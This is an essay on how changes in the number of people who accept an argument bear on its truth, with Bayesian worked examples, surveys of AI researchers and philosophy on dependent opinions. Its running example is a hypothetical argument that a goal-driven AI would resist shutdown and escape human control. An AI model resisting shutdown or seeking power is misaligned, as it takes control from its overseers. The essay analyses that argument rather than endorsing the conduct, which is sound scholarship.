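# When the growth or decline of an argument's support is evidence about its truth

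## What a change in support can and cannot show

People who cannot check an argument themselves often look at how many others accept it and whether that number is rising or falling. Two fields study when this is a good guide. Social epistemology, a branch of philosophy, studies how other people help or hinder our pursuit of the truth. The economics of social learning models how people change their beliefs after watching what others do. The problem now arises in practice in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers have put forward more arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe than anyone has time to examine.

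One of those arguments is that an AI system with a goal will tend to resist shutdown because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off, so a capable enough system might escape human control, with catastrophic results. Suppose that 5% of AI researchers accepted this argument in 2023 and 15% accept it in 2026. A reader who sees these figures has only an afternoon to consider the argument, and examining it properly would take months. What can the reader infer from the tripling about whether the argument is true?

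The percentages are hypothetical, but some real figures have moved almost as fast. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time equivalent workers in AI safety grew from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff doubled, from 300 to 600, while non-technical staff grew fivefold, from 100 to 500. YouGov's 2026 report *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

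Neither source counted the people who accept a particular argument, as opposed to its conclusion alone. The polling also makes it harder to treat the rise in support as evidence about the quality of the arguments, since both groups could have heard the same ones and only one group's views changed. Perhaps liberals had read more about AI, or perhaps party feeling explains most of the change; the percentages are consistent with either explanation.

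### Is it sound, is it true, is it worth studying?

The reader's question about the tripling combines three questions: whether the argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its steps support the conclusion as strongly as its adherents think; whether the conclusion is true; and whether the argument is worth more research. The answers can differ, as a famous episode in mathematics shows.

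In July 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, announced a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. He proposed colouring every region but one. Suppose that the last region has four neighbours, coloured in order red, yellow, green and blue. A chain of regions that alternate red and green starts at the red neighbour. If the chain never reaches the green neighbour, swapping the two colours along it frees red for the last region. If it does reach the green neighbour, it separates the yellow neighbour from the blue one, so swapping yellow and blue along the chain that starts at the yellow neighbour frees yellow.

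The reasoning is correct for a region with four neighbours, but Kempe's extension of it to five fails, and nobody published the mistake for eleven years. According to *The four colour theorem*, in the University of St Andrews' MacTutor history of mathematics archive, the proof received great acclaim, and Peter Guthrie Tait, a professor at Edinburgh, wrote two papers on the subject. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, pointed out the defect in what he called "the now apparently recognised proof". Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said that he could not repair it.

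The four-colour claim was still true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with 1,200 hours of computer time. So an observer who went by support in 1885 would have accepted a flawed argument and a true conclusion. After 1890, that observer had good reason to reject the proof and return to whatever confidence in the claim had seemed right before Kempe, but no reason to go lower, because Heawood had found no map that needs five colours. Abandoning Kempe's chains would also have been a mistake, because Appel and Haken's method relied on them.

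Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the relation between soundness and truth into a formula. Write A for "the argument is sound" and X for the conclusion. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound. The last term is the one people forget: the conclusion may hold for reasons that the argument missed. Ord and colleagues had reassuring arguments in mind. Suppose that a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, that there is one chance in a thousand of a flaw in the report, and that the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening if there is a flaw. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Even a report that declares the catastrophe impossible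 leaves some probability over, because its reasoning may be wrong.

### What other people's acceptance is evidence of

Other people's beliefs are evidence about an argument when those people have examined it. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a causal chain in which true claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe the claims. An outsider can reason backwards from the experts' belief to the truth of a claim, but someone who fully understands the argument learns much less from knowing who accepts it. Yudkowsky compares this to a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and, when on, makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time. If we know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. Once we know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and also learning that it is night doesn't change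 that.

Few readers of an argument about AI are in that second position. Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, and that the strength of a step can depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire. A commenter beneath the essay added that published arguments are often a small fraction of what persuaded their authors. Another warned, many years later, that audiences tend to overestimate their ability to judge technical arguments, and that a partial check can miss the single flaw that matters. Support is therefore worth consulting for someone with one afternoon, provided that it reflects somebody's examination of the argument.

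Economists use the term "private signal" for the evidence a person gets from their own examination, before looking at what others think. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with social information, which comes from watching or talking to other people. In the paper's simplest model, a claim is either true or false, and each person in a line receives a private signal that is correct with some fixed probability above one half. If everyone could see the signals of those ahead, a long enough line would come arbitrarily close to certainty. If people see only the choices of those ahead, accuracy stops improving at a ceiling, because later people can rationally follow the earlier choices and stop acting on their own signals (an information cascade).

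A survey of researchers resembles the worse of those two conditions, because it records who accepts the argument but not what each researcher found when examining it.

### The test

The prior and the likelihood ratio determine how far a change in support should shift a reader's confidence in a claim. The prior is the probability the reader gave the claim before the observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the observation is if the claim is true as if it is false. The reader converts the prior into odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

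The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real data. An American picked at random at the start of 2000 had about a 0.9% chance of dying that year. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with under 6% of those who lived. Learning that the person was at least 75 therefore has a likelihood ratio of about ten and raises the chance of death to 8.2%. This is strong evidence, but the person would still very probably live because the prior was so low.

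A change in support is evidence for an argument only to the extent that the change is more likely if the argument is sound than if it is not. A change that is equally likely in both cases is not evidence, however large it is. If unsound arguments are more likely to gain support, growth is evidence against the argument.

Under this rule, even a large change in support can be weak evidence. Suppose that support for an argument about AI danger tripled over three years, but that AI systems improved sharply in the same period and every argument about AI danger, good or bad, gained supporters as a result. The tripling would then be about as likely for an unsound argument as for a sound one, so it should hardly change the reader's confidence in the argument.

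### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of sound new arguments and 40% of unsound ones gain support over their first five years, and that the rest lose it. Suppose a reader also gives a new argument a 20% chance of being sound before seeing how its support changes. Out of 1,000 such arguments, 200 are sound and 800 are not, so 120 sound arguments and 320 unsound ones gain support. Sound arguments are therefore 120 of the 440 that gain support, which raises the probability that a growing argument is sound from 20% to about 27%. Of the 560 that lose support, 80 are sound, so a decline lowers the probability to about 14%.

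The likelihood ratio for growth is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5, so five years of growth have raised the reader's probability from one in five to a little over one in four.

These rates are inventions, and other rates would give other answers. The next table keeps the prior at 20% and varies the rest.

| Sound arguments that gain support | Unsound arguments that gain support | Probability of soundness after growth | Probability of soundness after decline |
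|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| 40% | 60% | 14% | 27% |

The row with 90% and 80% describes a boom, when nearly everything gains support. Growth is then almost worthless as evidence, but a loss of support despite the boom is a real reason to doubt an argument. The row with 30% and 5% describes a demanding audience that rarely takes up anything new, so growth there is strong evidence for an argument. In the last row, people prefer exciting arguments to careful ones, so growth is evidence against an argument and decline is evidence for it.

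The prior matters as much as the rates. Starting from 50%, the original rates of 60% and 40% would take the reader to 60% after growth and 40% after decline. New arguments about AI have no agreed prior, but records of published science give a rough sense of how often serious work contains errors. Ord and colleagues cite a modelled retraction rate for biomedical papers of between 0.1% and 1%, which they treat as a lower bound on serious flaws. They also cite a sample from two leading journals in which roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors. An informal argument about machines that do not yet exist has had much less checking than a journal paper, so a prior far below 90% seems reasonable, though whether it should be 20% or 40% is a matter of judgement.

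One person's acceptance of the argument would also have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if that person examined it alone and judges such arguments correctly 60% of the time. Ten such people, all working separately and all accepting the argument, would raise the reader's confidence in it from 20% to about 94%. So the researchers who joined between 2023 and 2026 might count as hundreds of separate opinions or roughly one, depending on how they came to join. A full Bayesian treatment would need the probability that each researcher would reach that view under each possible state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* calls this impractical in real cases. Two overall rates are a crude substitute, but a reader may be able to estimate them.

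All of these percentages are probabilities that the shutdown argument is sound. The formula from Ord and colleagues converts them into probabilities that its conclusion is true. For example, a catastrophe from loss of control might have a 50% probability if the argument is sound and 10% if it is not, because other arguments also support the conclusion. If the argument has a 20% chance of being sound, the probability of catastrophe is then 18%. Growth in support raises it to about 21%, and decline lowers it to about 16%. In percentage points, these changes are less than half as large as the changes in the probability of soundness, and they would be smaller still if the other arguments were stronger. When an argument for AI risk loses half its adherents, the effect on the conclusion therefore depends on how much of the case rested on that argument.

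A probability of 27% also doesn't settle whether to study the argument, which depends on what a researcher could find out and how many people are already working on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who care only about truth might all work on the most promising problem and leave others untouched. Rising support can make an argument more credible, but it can also draw in more researchers and so make an additional researcher's work less useful.

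### The checks, in order

The test requires knowing how often sound arguments gain support like this and how often unsound ones do, and the reader with the survey knows neither rate. The first six checks help to estimate these rates, and the last is for making a decision based on the estimates.

1. Find out what the figures count. Adherents of the argument, believers in its conclusion and paid staff are different populations.
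2. Estimate how independent the opinions are, since people who copied one another, or who all relied on one source, add little to the first of them.
3. Check for a cascade, in which later adherents followed earlier ones whatever their own examination had suggested.
4. Work out what the trend adds for someone who already knows the current level of support.
5. Find out why people joined or left. New evidence, a new employer and a new political mood can all produce the same curve.
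6. Compare the case with the record of science, which contains sound and unsound ideas whose fate is now clear.
7. Decide how to divide research attention, given that some arguments deserve study at a low probability and others have plenty of people on them already.

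## Establish what was counted

To measure the imagined rise in support for the shutdown argument from 5% to 15%, someone would have to present the argument to AI researchers and ask whether they accept it. Surveys rarely do this. Most published figures count something else, such as signatures, papers, jobs or page views, and any of these can grow while the number of people who accept the argument stays the same.

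A signature records agreement with the text of a statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) is a single sentence in favour of making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, with no argument. People who accept the shutdown argument could sign it, as could people who reject that argument but worry about AI-designed viruses. Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request to the US government from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, gave reasons as different as software vulnerabilities and the need for companies to coordinate. A signature count also cannot give a share of any population, because nobody records how many people read such a statement and declined to sign.

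Citation counts include criticism as well as approval. Heawood's refutation of Kempe would have added one to the citation count for Kempe's work. Employment figures depend on funding and vacancies. A grant can pay someone to look for the flaw in the shutdown argument, and that person counts as part of the AI safety workforce whatever they think of the argument.

Views and mentions measure attention. Katja Grace notes in *FAQ* (2025) that her first survey of AI researchers was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017. Posts that dismissed the survey were as much a part of that discussion as posts that praised it.

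Survey answers come closest to what the reader wants, but only if the question was the right one.

### How the wording changes the number

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research) reports the survey that is the best-known source of figures on how AI researchers see catastrophic risk. In October 2023, Grace, who works at the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part.

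All participants received a question that told them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each participant also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The share of people who answered "at least 10%" varied with the question:

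| What participants gave a probability for | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming that machines come to outperform humans at every task | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years | 41% |
| The same, with no time limit | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 51% |

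Some of this spread makes sense, since extinction within 100 years cannot be likelier than extinction at any time. The last two rows are harder to explain. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the bottom figure should not be higher than the one above it. With 1,321 answers to one question and 661 to the other, a four-point gap could be chance, but it was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps to 10% once just over half of them say 10% or more.

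Questions about timing produced much larger differences. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked.

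Two items in the survey did present participants with an argument. One described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, improve AI further, and within five years make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Participants judged how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance (41-60%)" in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so on this measure support for the argument did not change in seven years.

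The other item summarised a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system may do exactly what it is asked and still not deliver what people wanted. In 2023, 54% of those who answered thought the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on that problem today than on other problems in AI. A reader who saw only the 54% could easily have mistaken it for support for more research.

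The survey also covered a claim closely related to the shutdown argument, that advanced AI systems will seek power. Participants considered eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median below 50%. Someone could, without contradiction, give that trait a 30% chance and extinction a 10% chance. It would be odd to call that person an adherent of the power-seeking argument, but a count of adherents based on the extinction figures would include them.

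### What researchers name when nobody prompts them

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by a team at University College London of people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint server since 2020. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

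This 3% is compatible with the 38% from the earlier survey. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already happening. The two surveys roughly agree where their questions are similar. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% of participants chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh of eleven by the share who chose "extreme".

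Karanam, the member of the London team who did most of the sorting, drew a stronger conclusion. The title of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025) continues "Our survey suggests not". A question about people's single greatest worry can't show that, because people who name a different worry may still be concerned about this one. Karanam does add that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group wrote about controlling or aligning future AI.

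How much larger the share is depends on which related categories are included. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of answers, advanced AI 2.0%, unspecified safety fears 1.6% and human disempowerment 1.0%. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since some answers fell into several categories. That would put the combined group ahead of malicious use. But the misuse categories should then be combined too, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Everyday misuse is still well ahead, but the 3% figure for existential risk partly reflects how the answers were categorized.

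A survey's response rate depends on who is counted as responding. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their survey, while Grace reports 4%. Both are correct, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the survey and 4,260 ended up in the final dataset.

### The dispute over the 2023 survey

Several researchers objected to the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that some of them required people to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at everything. This is a fair objection to the question that produced the 38%, but the three questions on extinction didn't require that assumption and produced higher figures.

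Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This omission limits whom the figures represent. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had, but Grace and colleagues reported that seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen. This objection matters most for a reader who wants to judge an argument, because without a mechanism in the question, nobody can tell which argument an answer supports, or whether the person had one in mind.

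Critics also suspected that people already worried about extinction were more likely to answer. Grace replied that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at later questions. She also looked separately at participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

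This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5%. It also shows that the number may reflect little examination of the arguments. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who choose that option have no private signal about any argument, including the shutdown argument. Dietterich doubted that most participants were carrying out a careful risk analysis, and Grace's own data support him on this point. The survey is a good guide to what AI researchers will say about extinction when asked, but it is a poor count of how many have examined an argument and accepted it.

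### Why the surveys do not form a trend

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34% (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 2026). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

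| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | Authors at two AI conferences | Probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 48% gave at least 10%; median 5% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six AI conferences and journals | The same | 38% gave at least 10%; median 5% |
| June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | The one thing that most worries them | 3% named existential risk |
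| February 2026 | Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| November 2026 (reported) | AI researchers | Whether to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI | More than half in favour |

Only the first two rows report answers to the same question, so the medians of 5% in 2023 and 25% in 2026 don't show that fear of extinction rose fivefold. The February survey's organisers also warn that their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve attention. People who think the danger is negligible rarely choose to work on preventing it.

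Survey results can depend on who answers, even when the question and the year stay the same. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting exercise on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Readers can't tell from the word "experts" in a headline who answered or what they were asked. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts about the future of AI, its questions included how powerful AI labs would be by 2035 and what it would take for the Global South to benefit from AI.

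The February respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The median of 25% therefore combines estimates of different events.

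In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, and 30% chose "somewhat slower" and 5% "much slower". The November result of more than half isn't directly comparable with that 35%, because the 2023 question had no option to stop and asked what would make people hopeful, not what they want done. People may also prefer slower progress because they worry about jobs or hacking as well as extinction. Sandle's figure is therefore evidence about researchers' views on policy, but it doesn't show whether the shutdown argument has gained any adherents.

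### Conversion and composition

Even two surveys with the same question can mislead if the group surveyed has changed. Suppose a field has 200 people, 120 of whom accept an argument. Then 1,000 newcomers arrive, and 300 of them accept it too. The number of adherents has risen from 120 to 420, but their share of the field has fallen from 60% to 35%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Support can change because people change their minds (conversion) or because different people enter and leave the group (composition). In this example the whole change is composition. The same totals could also hide a great deal of conversion, as in the right-hand column here:

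| | Nobody changes their mind | Half of the original adherents give up the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Adherents among the original 200 | 120 | 60 |
| Adherents among the 1,000 newcomers | 300 | 360 |
| Total adherents | 420 | 420 |
| Share of the field | 35% | 35% |

These two histories should affect a reader's confidence differently. If 60 people who knew the argument well had dropped it, that would be a reason to look for the flaw they had found. But under either history, the surveys would show the number of supporters rising from 120 to 420 and their share falling from 60% to 35%.

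Departures can have the opposite effect. If 40 of the 80 sceptics in the original field leave for other work, the adherents' share rises from 60% to 75%, even though no sceptic has been persuaded.

Between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The fall shows how hard it is in practice to separate a change in opinion from a change in who was surveyed. The later survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but less worried newcomers are an unlikely explanation, because Grace and colleagues found that participants from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. Those participants made up 58% of the 2023 sample. If 48% of them had still given at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, the figure among everyone else would have had to be about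 24% to bring the total down to 38%.

Missing answers are harder to dismiss. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 participants answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the 179 people missing in 2022 had all given answers below 10%, the 2022 figure would have been about 36%, and there would have been no fall. That is the extreme case, and the true figure is probably somewhere between that and the reported one. The choice of statistic also matters, since the mean fell from 14% to 9% while the median stayed at 5%. The share of participants who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 68% to 70%. The ten-point drop in one year may have involved rather few people changing their minds.

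### What to record

For each figure, write down five things before drawing any conclusion from it.

- **Population:** who could have answered, how the researchers found them, and what fraction replied.
- **Question:** the exact wording, including anything people had to assume, and whether it named an argument or only a conclusion.
- **Date:** when people answered, which may be long before publication. The London team's 2026 paper reports answers from mid-2024.
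- **Share:** the number who agreed and the number who answered, so that growth in the field doesn't pass for growth in support.
- **Switches by the same people:** how many took up the argument between two dates and how many gave it up.

The last entry requires a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called LEAP, which surveys experts and superforecasters in waves; the fourth took place in November and December 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) covers predictions such as how well AI models will score on coding tests. A panel like this could also ask in every wave whether its members accept the shutdown argument, and record who switched and why. Where nobody has followed the same people, the entry should stay blank. The change in the overall share can't fill it, because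 a change of zero could mean that nobody moved or that fifty people moved each way.

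## Estimate how many independent opinions there are

Suppose the survey passes the first check. Of 1,000 AI researchers, 50 had read and accepted the shutdown argument in 2023, and 150 had in 2026. The reader now has to estimate how many separate judgements those 150 people represent.

### When every vote is separate

The mathematical case for trusting numbers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about group decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem needs two assumptions:

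- **Competence:** every member has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- **Independence:** whether one member is right makes no difference to the probability that another is.

If both hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. When each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11, 93% in a group of 51 and 98% in a group of 101. When each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows, and in a group of 101 it is right about 2% of the time.

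The theorem concerns majorities in general, before anyone knows the result of the vote. A reader who knows the result can use the margin to better estimate whether the majority is right. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (Jaksland, 2022) quotes an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which 50 people who are each right 60% of the time split 30 to 20. Assuming even odds at the start, the probability that the majority is right is more than 98%. The 20 dissenters cancel out 20 of the supporters, and the remaining ten supporters have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, which multiplies to about 58.

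In the imagined survey, 850 of the 1,000 researchers don't accept the shutdown argument, but only those who have examined it count as voters. The reader therefore needs to know how many researchers examined the argument and rejected it, as well as how many accept it.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their votes can still have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or even a noisy room. If one voter makes a mistake, the evidence is more likely to be misleading, so everyone else who relied on it is more likely to be mistaken too.

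Looking only at voters who share a given body of evidence does not rescue the theorem. Their remaining differences may well be independent, but the voters may not be competent on every question. Even people who are right more often than not across all questions will usually be wrong where their shared evidence is misleading. A large group therefore cannot do much better than its evidence. Jaksland gives an example which assumes that the shared evidence points to the truth 85% of the time and that each philosopher interprets it correctly 78.5% of the time. One philosopher is then right 70% of the time, and the majority is right 85% of the time, whether there are 94 philosophers or 931.

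### Does a follower add anything?

Suppose twenty researchers took the same course on AI risk, with the shutdown argument on the reading list, and all twenty accept it. If an outsider already knows that one of them accepts the argument, how much more evidence for it should the outsider take from the other nineteen?

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet their agreement is no reason to trust the guru more. To show why, Goldman breaks the likelihood ratio for two believers into two factors. For two researchers, X and Y, who accept an argument, it is

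[P(X accepts | sound) / P(X accepts | unsound)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, sound) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, unsound)]

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's acceptance adds no evidence. The factor is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not the argument is sound. Y's acceptance adds support only if, given that X accepts the argument, Y is more likely to accept it when it is sound than when it is not. Y could meet this condition without relying on X, for example by running a separate experiment. Y could also test X's reasons against objections that X never considered.

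On this account, the nineteen may add no evidence. Suppose the teacher endorses the shutdown argument and 80% of students accept whatever the teacher endorses, whether or not it is sound. An outsider who knows the teacher's view learns nothing more from the students. But suppose the students spend a term looking for flaws. Given that the first student accepted the argument, the second might have a 90% chance of accepting it if it is sound and a 60% chance if it is not. The second student's acceptance would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

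The philosopher John Pollock had suggested treating experts as independent by default when nothing is known about how they are connected. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field very often take ideas from the same third person.

David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2007) that followers have some value as evidence. Alves and Posselt illustrate his argument with a weather forecaster in their survey of this debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People who repeat the forecast may know nothing about weather but be good judges of forecasters. If several sensible people have chosen to rely on this forecaster, that is evidence that the forecaster is reliable, and so that the forecast is right.

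In *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, Alexandra (2014) finds this persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists took their view of human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

How much this helps the twenty researchers depends on whether they chose the course. If it was compulsory, their attendance is no evidence about the teacher. Suppose instead that they could choose between careful teachers, who are right about arguments 80% of the time, and careless ones, who are right half the time. An outsider who thinks the two kinds are equally common, and who starts with even odds that the argument is sound, should raise that to 65% once a teacher endorses it. If students are twice as likely to choose a careful teacher, one student's choice raises it to 70%. Similar choices by more students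 can raise it further, but never above 80%, because they are evidence only about whether the teacher is careful, and careful teachers are still wrong 20% of the time.

Coady's point is therefore compatible with Goldman's condition. A teacher who endorses a sound argument is more likely to be careful than one who endorses an unsound argument, so a student who tends to choose careful teachers is more likely to accept a teacher's argument if it is sound. The disagreement is over how often followers can pick good leaders. People can check a weather forecaster every day, but students of AI risk rarely find out whether their teacher was right about a catastrophe that has not happened, so their choice of teacher deserves less weight.

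In 2013, Jennifer Lackey argued more directly against the usual principle that an opinion adds no support if it depends completely on the opinion of an epistemic peer (someone with the same evidence and equal ability). She distinguishes two kinds of follower. An autonomous follower checks that the source is reliable, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with other things they know, while a non-autonomous follower just repeats what the source says.

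Lackey argues that autonomous followers add support because they have checked something. Parrots add none, but they don't form beliefs rationally, so they are not peers and the principle does not apply to them. So no kind of dependence makes the principle true.

By Lackey's standard, if the nineteen researchers read the list critically, their opinions provide some evidence. That seems right, but it leaves open whether they provide as much as the opinions of nineteen strangers or hardly any. Lackey also denies that the amount of support tracks the amount of independence, so someone who needs a number needs another method.

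In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Barnett defends the principle with a case in which everybody is rational and competent. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people judge by the way it struts. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should give each answer a 50% chance, because only two methods have been tried.

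The millions count as one, even if they have never met, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree. Barnett defines two people's opinions as completely dependent if an observer who knew the first could have been certain of the second in advance. Complete independence requires that learning the first opinion makes the second neither more nor less likely, whether we suppose the claim true or suppose it false. The supposition is needed because two reliable people will often agree simply by both being right.

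Barnett illustrates the difference with logic students. Suppose Beth is right five times in six on questions with two possible answers, and Chad gives the same answer as Beth.

| How Chad reached his answer | Probability that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Copied Beth | 83% |
| Copied Beth, but would have caught half of her mistakes | 91% |
| Worked alone, and is as reliable as Beth | 96% |
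| Is as reliable as Beth, and never makes a mistake on the same question | 100% |

Agreement between two people who have different strengths, or who usually look for reasons to disagree, can be stronger evidence than agreement between two people who merely work separately. The last row is an extreme case of this.

Barnett also describes a class whose teacher explains some topics well and others badly, so the students tend to get the same questions right and wrong. The twenty researchers are in a similar position because they share a reading list. If, as Jaksland assumes, the list points the right way 85% of the time and each researcher interprets it correctly 78.5% of the time, one researcher's acceptance would raise an outsider's confidence from 50% to 70%, and acceptance by all twenty would raise it to 85%. Two researchers with separate reading lists would raise it to about 84%, so on these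 figures the twenty are worth about two independent people.

Barnett's account is the most useful of the four for someone who has counted an argument's supporters, because it replaces a dispute about what dependence is with a question the reader can try to answer: how surprising would disagreement among these people have been before the results were known?

### The effective number

For large groups there is a convenient approximation. If n people hold opinions with an average correlation of r, their effective number is

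n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation is 0 when opinions are independent and 1 when everyone always agrees. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary if the whole process were repeated. If we score each opinion as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and call the variance of a single score v, the average of n independent scores has a variance of v/n. If the scores have correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the size of the independent group whose average would vary by the same amount.

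| People | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 10 | 2 |

As the group grows, the effective number of independent opinions approaches a ceiling of 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, no group counts as more than ten independent people. Tripling the support from 50 adherents to 150 would then add less than one independent opinion, raising the effective number from about 8.5 to 9.4.

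These differences greatly affect what a reader should believe. Suppose that 1,000 researchers all accept an argument, and that each one's acceptance, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the correlation between their opinions is 0.1, they count as roughly ten independent opinions, which would raise a reader's probability from 20% to about 94%, as in the earlier example. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as roughly two, which would raise it only to 36%.

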